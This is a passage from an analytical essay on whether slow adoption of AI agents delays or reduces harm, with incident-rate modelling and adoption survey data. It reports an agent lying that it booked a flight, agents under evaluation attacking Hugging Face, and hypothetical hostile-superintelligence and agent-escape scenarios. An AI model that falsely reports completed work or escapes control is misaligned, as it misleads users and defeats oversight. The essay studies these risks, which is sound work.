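Cruise's case follows a similar order, though the evidence is thinner. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* describes a crash between a Cruise taxi and an emergency vehicle only days after Cruise and its main rival won approval for all-day paid service in San Francisco. Cruise later lost its licence, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

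The penalties therefore limited harm without delaying its start. Once Uber and Cruise had left the business, they could not injure anyone else with a self-driving car. Transport safety often improves this way, after harm has already occurred. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, partly credits the safety board's study of past crashes for a dramatic improvement in air safety.

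The threat of losing a licence may have made all four companies more careful than they would otherwise have been, and so delayed harm somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor credit it as a check. But it didn't restrain Uber enough, and the date when harm began depended on Uber.

Cars differ from AI agents in ways that support both sides of the argument. A car is dangerous as soon as it is on a public road, but an agent is dangerous only if it has access to something important. However, a car can harm only people near it, and its owner is usually easy to identify after a crash. An agent sending messages from a stolen account could harm people in several countries before anyone identifies its owner. The car comparison supports the sufficiency claim for agents that have dangerous permissions, but it doesn't show how common such agents are.

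### Laboratories, governments and armies

The AI Futures Project considers the AI laboratories, the government and the military the most important adopters, and its argument depends more on them than on doctors and lawyers. How fast AI spreads through the rest of the economy has little bearing on how fast these three adopt it.

The laboratories adopt AI first because they face the fewest obstacles. They are lightly regulated, their staff are skilled at using AI, and they can use a new model as soon as they have built it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research inside the laboratories until it produces superintelligence, which could then overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that better technical design could remove those obstacles, so whether harm could arise this way depends on who is right about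 recursive self-improvement. A laboratory can also do harm without recursive self-improvement, as OpenAI did when agents it was evaluating attacked Hugging Face.

The AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This figure has the same weakness as the figures for doctors, because it does not show what the employees used AI for. The group also suggests that AI could influence how governments regulate AI, which might speed up adoption further.

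The AI Futures Project's evidence on the military is $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but it admits that it doesn't know the details of how the military uses AI. Its better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor play down arms races while excluding military AI, even though armed forces are central to arms races. The US military depends on civilian companies for its most advanced AI, so a government that fears falling behind may hesitate to restrain those companies. If so, excluding military AI also weakens the normal-technology argument about civilian AI.

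However, adopting AI early does not make any of the three permissive. A laboratory might give its staff a new model on the first day and still log everything the model does. To show that early adoption leads to harm, the group needs evidence about permissions and oversight, and its reply contains little of this beyond the case of Grok.

The later parts of the reply show that the AI Futures Project's greatest fear is a hostile superintelligence, which has little to do with careless deployers. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, but it doubts that AI will. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the world's attackers into Mossad (Israel's intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad.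 The group thinks email filters and similar defences would fail against a hostile superintelligence in the same way, so developers must avoid creating one. The sufficiency claim doesn't depend on superintelligence as this argument does, so a reader who finds superintelligence incoherent can still worry about what one careless company might do with an ordinary agent.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group's second example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the growth in cases with people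 who trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. Those who waited for proof that the virus would spread lost time they could have used to prepare. Society could lose time in the same way with AI if it uses the years that slow diffusion provides to establish whether a risk is real.

Finally, the AI Futures Project asks what follows if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about timing. They give no date for the world beyond their forecast, so the group guesses from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they mean 50 to 100 years. Even then, it argues, people should start preparing now, just as people today wish that earlier generations had acted on climate change, public debt and antibiotic resistance. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks late harm makes preparation unnecessary, but less of an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want incident reporting, whistleblower protection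 and transparency rules now. The AI Futures Project wants the same measures and calls the two perhaps 75% allies.

### What both camps agree on

In November 2025, several authors from the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

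AI 2027 comes close to the normal-technology view on diffusion. Both camps expect AI to spread gradually through the economy until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build what they need to use it. In a footnote to the Asterisk statement, the AI 2027 team adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before that point. The team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Both camps also think diffusion is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use AI against attacks, but they don't recommend pushing AI into everything as fast as possible.

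The agreement about agents was more cautious. None of the authors would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected AI before strong AGI to be mostly a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods. Kapoor and Narayanan's own concession of May 2026 about long-running agents suggests that this expectation has held up poorly. Their caution about reliability may have held up better, because an agent can work for many hours and still make a serious mistake.

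The Asterisk statement also advises people to assume that any of today's AI systems may be misaligned, and to avoid giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. It says that no current system should have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. The AI 2027 team accepts that this might change once researchers can rigorously show that a system is safe. The statement contains no forecast that everyone will follow this advice.

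Unreliability slows adoption by people who check an agent's work, but it makes agents more dangerous when used by people who don't. In the Asterisk statement's example, an agent gets lost on the airline's website, fails to book the flight and then lies that it has booked it. A careful travel agency would notice and stop using the agent. Someone who reads only the agent's reports would find out at the airport, and might by then have trusted it with other tasks, such as paying the rent.

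## Does slower adoption delay the first harm or reduce the total?

If three reckless law firms let agents act without restriction, slow adoption by the other 297 firms in the city won't stop those three from causing harm, but it may still reduce the total. A small model shows how large each effect could be. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody yet has the data to replace them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, also has to assume how severe losses will be, because insurers have no systematic claims history for agents. It looks for conclusions that hold under explicit assumptions.

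### The model

Divide deployers into types, such as permissive and cautious. Let nᵢ(t) be the number of deployers of type i who are running agents at time t, measured in years. Let hᵢ be their incident rate, the expected number of harmful incidents per deployer per year. Across all types, incidents then arrive at the rate

L(t) = Σ nᵢ(t) hᵢ

per year. For example, 200 deployers with an incident rate of 0.1 and 1,000 with a rate of 0.01 would together produce 20 + 10 = 30 incidents a year.

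If incidents happen independently of each other, they form a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive at random. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson combining and splitting etc* (2011), a set of lecture slides, shows that the rates of independent Poisson processes add, so the model can sum the rates over the types. According to the slides, many small independent processes also combine into something close to a Poisson process, even if none of them is one. The model therefore still approximately holds if a single firm's incidents come in clusters, as long as they don't affect other firms.

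The chance that no incident has happened by time t is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ L(u) du).

The integral is the expected number of incidents up to time t. At a steady two incidents a year, the chance of a year without any is e⁻², or about 14%. LibreTexts' *Non-homogeneous Poisson Processes*, a textbook section by Robert Gallager, derives the formula for rates that change over time. The median wait for the first incident is the time at which the integral reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, because the chance that an incident has happened by then is 50%. The integral grows faster as more deployers join, and actuaries call it "operational time", according to a study note from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2008).

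Let sᵢ be the average severity of an incident of type i. The expected total harm up to time t is then

∫₀ᵗ Σ nᵢ(u) hᵢ sᵢ du.

Both formulas add up incidents over time, but one stops at the first incident and the other at the end of the whole period. The wait for the first incident, which may be a matter of days, therefore depends only on who runs agents during that wait, while the total depends on everyone who runs them during the whole period.

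### One thousand permissive deployers

Suppose 1,000 permissive deployers start on the first day, and each has 0.05 incidents a year. Over the next 20 years, 99,000 cautious deployers join at an even pace, and each has 0.001 incidents a year. The permissive group eventually makes up only 1% of deployers, but it causes 50 incidents a year from the start. The cautious group causes almost none at first and 99 a year once everyone has joined.

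The median wait for the first incident is about five days. Over 20 years, the permissive deployers cause 1,000 incidents and the cautious ones 990, for a total of 1,990.

If the cautious deployers take 40 years to join instead of 20, the median wait for the first incident is still five days. By the fifth day, about 70 cautious deployers would have joined in the faster case and 35 in the slower one, and neither group is likely to have caused an incident. But the 20-year total falls from 1,990 incidents to 1,495, because the cautious deployers cause only 495 of them.

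The five days follow from assuming 50 incidents a year of any severity. Onset refers to harm of a stated severity, which may be much rarer. Suppose that only one incident in 1,000 is severe enough to count. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that if each event in a Poisson process has the same independent chance of being selected, the selected events also form a Poisson process, with a proportionally lower rate. The median wait for a severe incident is then 9.4 years if the cautious deployers join over 20 years, and 10.9 years if they join over 40.

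Slow diffusion therefore delays the first harm if the harm is rare enough. By the tenth year, many cautious deployers have adopted agents, and their incidents affect when the first harm occurs. Even so, stretching diffusion by 20 years postpones the first severe incident by only a year and a half.

### A late start and a slow spread

Incidents at cautious deployers may also do more harm, because these deployers include hospitals and banks, whose systems are more valuable than a hobbyist's laptop. Suppose that an incident at a permissive deployer causes one unit of harm and an incident at a cautious one causes 100. The 20-year total is then 1,000 + 99,000 = 100,000 units if diffusion takes 20 years, and 1,000 + 49,500 = 50,500 units if it takes 40. In this example, slower diffusion prevents almost half the harm over the 20 years because it delays adoption where incidents do the most harm.

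In this version, only cautious deployers can have a costly incident, so nobody can cause one on the first day. Even so, slow diffusion raises the median wait for the first costly incident only from 6.3 months to 9.

The reason is that if N cautious deployers join evenly over T years, and each has an incident rate of h, the expected number of incidents by time t is Nht²/2T. Time is squared because, as it passes, each deployer has longer to make a mistake and there are also more deployers. Setting the expression equal to ln 2 gives a median wait of

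t = √(2T ln 2 / Nh).

The wait grows with the square root of the diffusion time, so doubling the diffusion time makes the wait about 41% longer.

If instead no cautious deployer may start for the first five years, and all of them then join over 20 years as before, the first costly incident comes exactly five years later.

| How the cautious deployers adopt | Median wait for any incident | Median wait for a costly incident | Total harm over 20 years |
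|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years, starting now | 5 days | 6.3 months | 100,000 units |
| Over 40 years, starting now | 5 days | 9 months | 50,500 units |
| Over 20 years, starting in five years | 5 days | 5 years 6 months | 56,700 units |

The 40-year spread and the five-year delay reduce total harm by similar amounts, but the spread postpones the first costly incident by less than three months, while the delay postpones it by the full five years. Nobody in the group can cause harm until the delay ends, whereas a slow spread lets a few people cause harm at first, and when the whole group is large, those few may be enough to cause a costly incident.

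Medicine has both a late start and a slow spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that AI coding assistants took one to four years to become widely adopted among software developers. AI healthcare systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors. Regulatory approval causes a late start, because no hospital can lawfully use the product without it. Training is closer to a slow spread, because one hospital may finish years before another. The three to five years include both, so they don't show how long the first serious error would be delayed.

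The slow-diffusion argument also combines a slow spread with a late start. Its evidence that consequential deployment takes decades mostly shows a slow spread. The late start comes from the access condition, under which a system gets consequential powers only after proving itself in lesser work. In the model, this condition accounts for nearly all of the delay in the first costly incident.

But a late start delays the first costly incident reliably only if nearly everyone waits. If 1% of the cautious deployers, 990 of them, ignore the five-year delay and start at once, the median wait for that incident falls from five and a half years to 8.4 months. If only 99 ignore it, the median is still 5.3 years, but there is a 39% chance of a costly incident before the five years are over. A rule that 99% of hospitals obey would therefore prevent most of the harm during those years without delaying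 the first incident by much.

### The shape of the adoption curve

Adoption seldom follows a straight line. Hybrid corn, for example, spread through Iowa along an S-shaped curve. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) lists several models of this kind, including the logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off.

The wait for the first costly incident depends heavily on how adoption begins. If the share of cautious deployers who have joined follows a logistic curve from 1% to 99% over 20 years, the median wait is 7.3 months. If the rise takes 40 years, the median wait is 7.8 months. Slow diffusion makes even less difference here than it does when adoption is linear, because 990 cautious deployers are already running agents on the first day.

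Suppose that the curve begins with only 10 cautious deployers and takes 20 years to reach all but 10. The median wait is 4.5 years, and stretching the curve to 40 years raises it to 7.6. This is the best case for the slow-diffusion argument. If a dangerous field has almost no deployers at first and very few for years, slow adoption delays the first harm much as a late start would. A survey that finds 2% adoption in two countries cannot show whether this condition holds, because 2% of 99,000 deployers is already 1,980.

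None of these curves changes the five-day wait for an incident of any kind, since the permissive deployers still start on the first day.

### Learning from incidents

Once all the cautious deployers have joined, the model produces 149 incidents a year, whether diffusion took 20 years or 40. By year 40, the slower path has led to 3,980 incidents and the faster one to 4,970, and the difference of 990 stays the same from then on. To reduce harm further, people would have to use the extra time to make incidents rarer or less severe.

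The model so far assumes that nobody makes corrections after an incident. Such corrections can reduce later harm, as they did with Uber and Cruise. If the permissive deployers halved their incident rate after the first week, for example, they would cause about 500 incidents over 20 years instead of 1,000.

How much slow diffusion helps depends on how people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which wider use of a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which knowledge improves with time. Suppose that researchers will find a way to make agents safer in year five, however many people use them. Cautious deployers will have caused 62 incidents by then with 20-year diffusion, and 31 with 40-year diffusion. But if it takes 100 incidents to find the fault, both paths lead to 100 incidents before the fix. The expected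 number reaches 100 after 6.4 years with 20-year diffusion and after 9 years with 40-year diffusion.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a regulator should act when an AI company controls the scale of a technology and doesn't bear all the harm, or gains more than its share of the benefit. In their model, scaling up is irreversible, so a company that moves quickly may learn too late that the technology is dangerous. The best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as new information arrives. It gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns. If the set of possible scales is finite, it's also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still have reason to follow later.

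Their main results concern learning, but they also consider mitigation, such as safety research or new institutions. In their model, a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, and they assume this change is no easier at larger scales and may be harder. Slower adoption therefore gives society more time for mitigation and lets it spend more of that time at smaller scales, where mitigation may be easier.

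This is a good argument for slow diffusion as a way to limit total harm. It is weaker as an argument about the first harm, because one company chooses the scale in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, whereas agents have many separate deployers. A cap that allows 1,000 deployers in the first year does little to delay the first incident if the most eager 1,000 are also the most careless. The same kind of cap could delay the start, by staying at zero for five years, or slow the spread, by rising a little every year. Irreversibility is also a strong assumption for agents, because authorities can sometimes withdraw a technology from use, as when Cruise lost its licence.

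### When one fault affects many deployers

The assumption that losses are independent is doubtful when thousands of firms rely on the same AI model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of such a model. The date would still be random, but the independence of losses "fails sharply" because every insured party that used the model would have a claim at the same time. A premium high enough to cover the largest possible combined loss would be more than buyers would plausibly pay.

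If the expected number of incidents stays the same, shared faults delay the first one on average. Suppose the permissive deployers' 50 incidents a year come in batches of 50, perhaps because a supplier releases one faulty update a year. The expected total over 20 years is still 1,000, but the median wait for the first incident rises from five days to 8.3 months. An observer could therefore infer very little about how much harm to expect from eight months without an incident.

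Slow diffusion limits the damage from a shared fault. In year 10, a fault could reach 49,500 cautious deployers if diffusion takes 20 years, but only 24,750 if it takes 40. The fault may occur on the same date in both cases, since a supplier can release a bad update to 1,000 customers as easily as to 50,000.

Attackers can also make incidents depend on one another. A criminal who succeeds against one firm may try the same attack on every other firm with the same agent, so the first incident makes later ones more likely. The total can easily include the expected number of copycat attacks, but the Poisson formula would no longer describe their timing.

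### When capability changes the incident rate

A weak agent may be incapable of some kinds of harm. Suppose that each permissive deployer starts with 0.00005 incidents a year of some serious kind, and that the rate doubles every year as agents become more capable. With 1,000 such deployers, the median wait for the first serious incident is 3.4 years. With 100, it is 6.6 years. Reducing the number of permissive deployers by 90% therefore delays the first incident by a little over three years, roughly the time it takes for each deployer's rate to rise tenfold. In this version, slow diffusion may appear to have caused a delay that was mainly due to agents not yet being capable of the harm.

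Incident rates could also fall as agents become more reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that incidents per unit of use are falling, using rough measures such as public incident databases, lawsuits, message counts and companies' spending on AI. But the model uses the rate per deployer, which also depends on how much each deployer uses agents. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per task but performs ten times as many tasks causes five times as many incidents.

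The paper also finds that the largest losses seem to be growing. It contrasts a 2022 incident in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with wrongful-death lawsuits and 2026 cases about AI systems practising law without authorisation. These are examples rather than a measured trend, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that the AI caused the harm. But if severity rises over time, slow diffusion reduces harm by less than the model suggests, because it delays incidents to years when each one does more harm.

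More capable agents might also spread faster. Sarma and colleagues describe a view, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject, that advanced systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. If this is right, diffusion could begin on the 40-year path and then suddenly speed up, just as agents become capable of greater harm.

### Harms that need wide adoption

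Some harms can't happen until many people use agents. If a few traders' agents all sell at once, those traders can lose money, but a market crash requires agents to control a large share of trading. If a harm becomes possible only once half the cautious deployers have joined, it can begin in year 10 when diffusion takes 20 years and in year 20 when it takes 40. Slower diffusion therefore does delay the onset of such harms, in proportion to how long diffusion takes.

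If agents do harm mainly when they deal with other agents, the incident rate might grow with the square of the number of deployers, because doubling the deployers roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If deployers join at a steady rate, starting from zero, the median wait for the first harm then grows with the diffusion time to the power of two thirds. Doubling the diffusion time lengthens that wait by 59%. The increase is 41% for harm that each cautious deployer can do alone, and zero for harm that the initial permissive deployers do within days.

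### Very large losses

The model uses an average severity for each type to calculate the total, but averages can mislead when a few losses make up most of the total. *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, gives the example of 15 years of insurance claims by a multinational oil company. The largest of the 393 claims made up 26% of the total, and the ten largest made up 55%.

Statisticians describe such losses as heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed distribution has tail index a if the chance of a loss exceeding x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵃ for large x. When the index is smaller, the largest losses make up a larger share of the total. For example, losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million if a = 1, but a fifth as common if a = 0.7.

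The largest of n such losses grows roughly as n to the power 1/a. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a short argument. If each of n losses has a 1/n chance of exceeding some level, about one of them should exceed it. Setting x⁻ᵃ equal to 1/n and solving for x gives n^(1/a). Smith and Weissman give a rigorous version, and Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) cover the theory of such maxima in *Extremal Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on heavy tails.

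How heavy the tail is for agents, nobody knows. Cybercrime and data breaches offer the closest comparison, and the estimates disagree:

- Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an index of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each breach.
- *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports values of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses.
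- *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which uses data on cyber complaints, arrives at the equivalent of about 1.2.

A distribution with an index of 1 or less has no finite average, so the severity sᵢ doesn't exist and the formula for expected harm can't be applied. The losses recorded so far still have an average, but the next large loss may change it greatly.

Real losses have a ceiling, if only because the world contains a limited number of people and dollars. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records, when breaches of more than a billion had already happened. It also found that a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's, fitted large hacks as well as a power law with a ceiling did. A ceiling makes the average finite again, but the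 average may depend mostly on where the ceiling is. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) notes that there have been too few cyber catastrophes to test directly whether their losses follow a power law, so it assumes that smaller incidents come from the same distribution.

Heavy tails can strengthen the case that slow diffusion limits harm. In the earlier version, where both types of deployer draw their losses from the same distribution, the slower path reduces the number of incidents by a quarter. The largest loss would then typically be about 34% smaller with a tail index of 0.7, and about 21% smaller with an index of 1.2.

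The largest loss could still come early. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, when a Poisson process has a constant rate and a known number of events, each event is equally likely to fall at any point in the period. The worst of the permissive deployers' 1,000 or so incidents therefore has a 5% chance of happening in each of the 20 years, including the first, however slowly everyone else adopts agents.

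### When one incident is a catastrophe

We can separate when harm starts from how much there is in total as long as the first incident is a small part of that total. Suppose instead that one incident in 10,000, at either type of deployer, is a catastrophe that does a million units of harm, and that every other incident does one unit. Suppose also that the catastrophe can happen only once, perhaps because society would ban agents afterwards or be unable to run them.

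With 20-year diffusion, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is 18%. The expected harm from it is 180,000 units, about 90 times as much as from all other incidents combined. The expected total harm by a given date is therefore roughly the chance that a catastrophe has happened by then, multiplied by the harm it would cause. That chance is one minus the chance of no catastrophe by then, which is the same formula used for onset.

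Slow diffusion then affects both. If the cautious deployers take 40 years to join instead of 20, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years falls from 18% to 14%. If incident rates stayed constant for long enough, the median date of the catastrophe would move from year 53 to year 60. The delay is about seven years because the average cautious deployer joins ten years later, and cautious deployers eventually account for about two thirds of incidents.

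The result depends on which deployers could cause the catastrophe. If only cautious deployers could cause it, for instance because it requires control of a power grid, slow diffusion would roughly halve the 20-year chance, from 9.4% to 4.8%. If only permissive deployers could, the chance would be 9.5% on either path. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an inconspicuous deployer whose agent escapes is closer to the permissive case, though slow adoption by hospitals and banks might leave the agent fewer important systems to exploit.

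A catastrophe also removes most of the benefit of learning from incidents. Society would have to learn from smaller incidents, and there are about 50 of these in the model in the first year alone. They help only if they resemble the catastrophe closely enough to reveal its cause and if someone with the power to prevent it is paying attention.

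## How widely are agents used, and how much are they allowed to do?

Real data can replace only some of the model's invented numbers. Surveys measure how many firms use AI, and some count agents separately, but very few measure what people allow their agents to do.

### AI of any kind

The best regular measure of typical adoption comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks it surveys about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business is asked once every twelve weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, describes a change in the survey's AI question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks to produce goods or services. It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers a firm that uses a chatbot only for marketing. Among firms with at least 250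 employees, about 12% answered yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026, but most of that increase probably came from the change in wording.

With the new question, the share of all US firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running tabulation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. If adoption kept rising at this rate, half of US firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029. Health care, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI down, was slightly above the average at 27.6%, though that figure doesn't show whether firms used AI to help with diagnoses or with letters to patients.

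The most recent figure, 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, comes from a third version of the question. After an executive order renamed AI in federal documents, the Bureau started asking firms about their use of "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms that didn't know whether they used it then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "don't know" answers, but small differences between results from before and after the rewording are weak evidence of a change in AI use.

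Firms have so far predicted their own adoption well. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. Those firms expected adoption to reach about 22% within six months, and it did so almost exactly. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded (some 117,000 firms), so the estimates depend on whether firms that ignore surveys resemble firms that answer them. Still, this gradual, foreseeable rise is what one would expect on the normal-technology view.

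Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several and concludes that there is no single adoption rate. The Ramp AI Index, for example, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives, while the European Central Bank asked consumers about their own work (Hürriyet Daily News, *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*).

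| Reported by | Sample | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US firms with employees | Any use in the last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Hürriyet Daily News | Eurozone workers | Use at work at least weekly | August 2026 | 44% |
| Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
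| Benaich | 1,719 respondents to a McKinsey survey in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Large organisations push the figures up. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and one department's regular use is enough for such an organisation to count as a regular user. The Census data show the same effect. In late 2025 and early 2026, 18% of firms used AI, but the share was 32% when Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees.

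Most people still use AI only lightly. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and that nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Only about 18% of employed respondents to a European Central Bank survey used AI at work every day.

These figures are unlikely to settle the argument about speed. In their AI as Normal Technology guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of how fast AI was spreading, and complained that each side seemed to grow more certain of its interpretation as more evidence arrived. People who expect slow change can cite the 1.5 hours, and those who expect fast change can cite the number of US firms using AI, which rose 42% in under a year, but neither figure counts agents.

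### From AI to agents

The clearest figures for agents come from McKinsey's annual survey, published in August as *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" means roughly that an organisation has gone beyond trials and is extending its use of agents.

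Organisations that have taken agents past the trial stage have usually done so in only a small part of their operations. According to McKinsey figures in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. A bank that scales agents in its IT department counts towards the 40%, even if no agent has access to customers' accounts.

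Small businesses also use AI much more than they use agents. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US training programme for small-business owners, and 86% used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that of those AI users, 86% relied on standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and only 18% used agentic AI. But 54% used AI features inside other software, including QuickBooks AI Agents, so some owners may run an agent without thinking of it as one. The sample is also unusual, because people who complete a bank-sponsored business course are probably keener than most to try new tools.

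According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 15% of US small-business owners had fully integrated AI into their core operations. This supports the slow-diffusion argument, since most of these businesses have not reorganised around AI. However, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. This is a problem for the access condition, because a business with no policy has no agreed standard for when to give an agent more power.

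Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, about 13 times as long as the executives spend using AI of any kind. Programmers and executives have different jobs, so this is not a like-for-like comparison, but it shows that an average across the workforce is a poor guide to how much the heaviest users use agents.

Adopters can also use AI more while their number barely changes. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* tracks requests from its business users between 20 April and 22 November 2026. Weekly requests per active user rose to 3.5 times their earlier level for its most advanced reasoning models, but to only 1.4 times for all models. A survey of whether firms use AI would not record this increase, but in the model, heavier use can raise each deployer's incident rate.

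### Tools that read and tools that act

An agent can do only what its tools allow. If it can search a calendar but not edit it, the worst it can do with the calendar is misread or reveal an appointment. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, therefore studied the tools rather than the agents in *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

Stein's data come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), currently the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering an agent one or more tools. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and had a language model sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools help an agent plan or calculate, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a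 file or sending an email. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the classifications.

Of the published tools, 36% could act and 51% could only read. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Among tools published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. The main reason for both increases was the popularity of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

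Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers, and he counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads email and nine that send, delete or file it, a person who installs it just to get summaries adds one perception tool and nine action tools to the count. Stein also acknowledges that developers may download a tool to try it out and then never use it. The 65% therefore reflects what people enable agents to do, which may be much more than what the agents actually do. The tools an agent can access limit the damage it can cause if it makes a mistake or falls for a malicious instruction.

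Monthly downloads of MCP servers have grown much faster than the number of firms using AI, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The increase looks so large partly because the MCP standard was only two months old at the start of that period, so downloads were growing from a low base. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work, which suggests that agents with broad powers have spread very quickly within one profession.

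Most action tools support medium-stakes work. Stein judged the stakes from a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Few tools served the highest-scoring occupations, and those that did usually handled the less dangerous tasks in them. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. This is good evidence that developers of public tools have been cautious in medicine, although private deployments may go further.

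Finance is the exception, as Stein found far more action tools for high-stakes financial occupations than the general pattern would predict. The number of public servers with tools for making payments grew more than thirtyfold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which is about 8% of all the servers he collected. Many cryptocurrency payments cannot be reversed, and an agent needs no licence to make one.

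Users willing to install unofficial tools also don't have to wait for the big suppliers. A developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on 5 December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added its own calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025 and eight months before OpenAI did so in August. During those months, users could already connect an agent to a calendar, regardless of any checks the two companies were carrying out.

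### Do agents earn their permissions?

The access condition implies that people watch an agent closely at first and give it more freedom as it proves reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the most direct test so far. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

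Experienced users still paid attention to the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That resembles the gradual trust Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It suits programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but it would suit payments less well, because interrupting the agent after the money has gone is too late.

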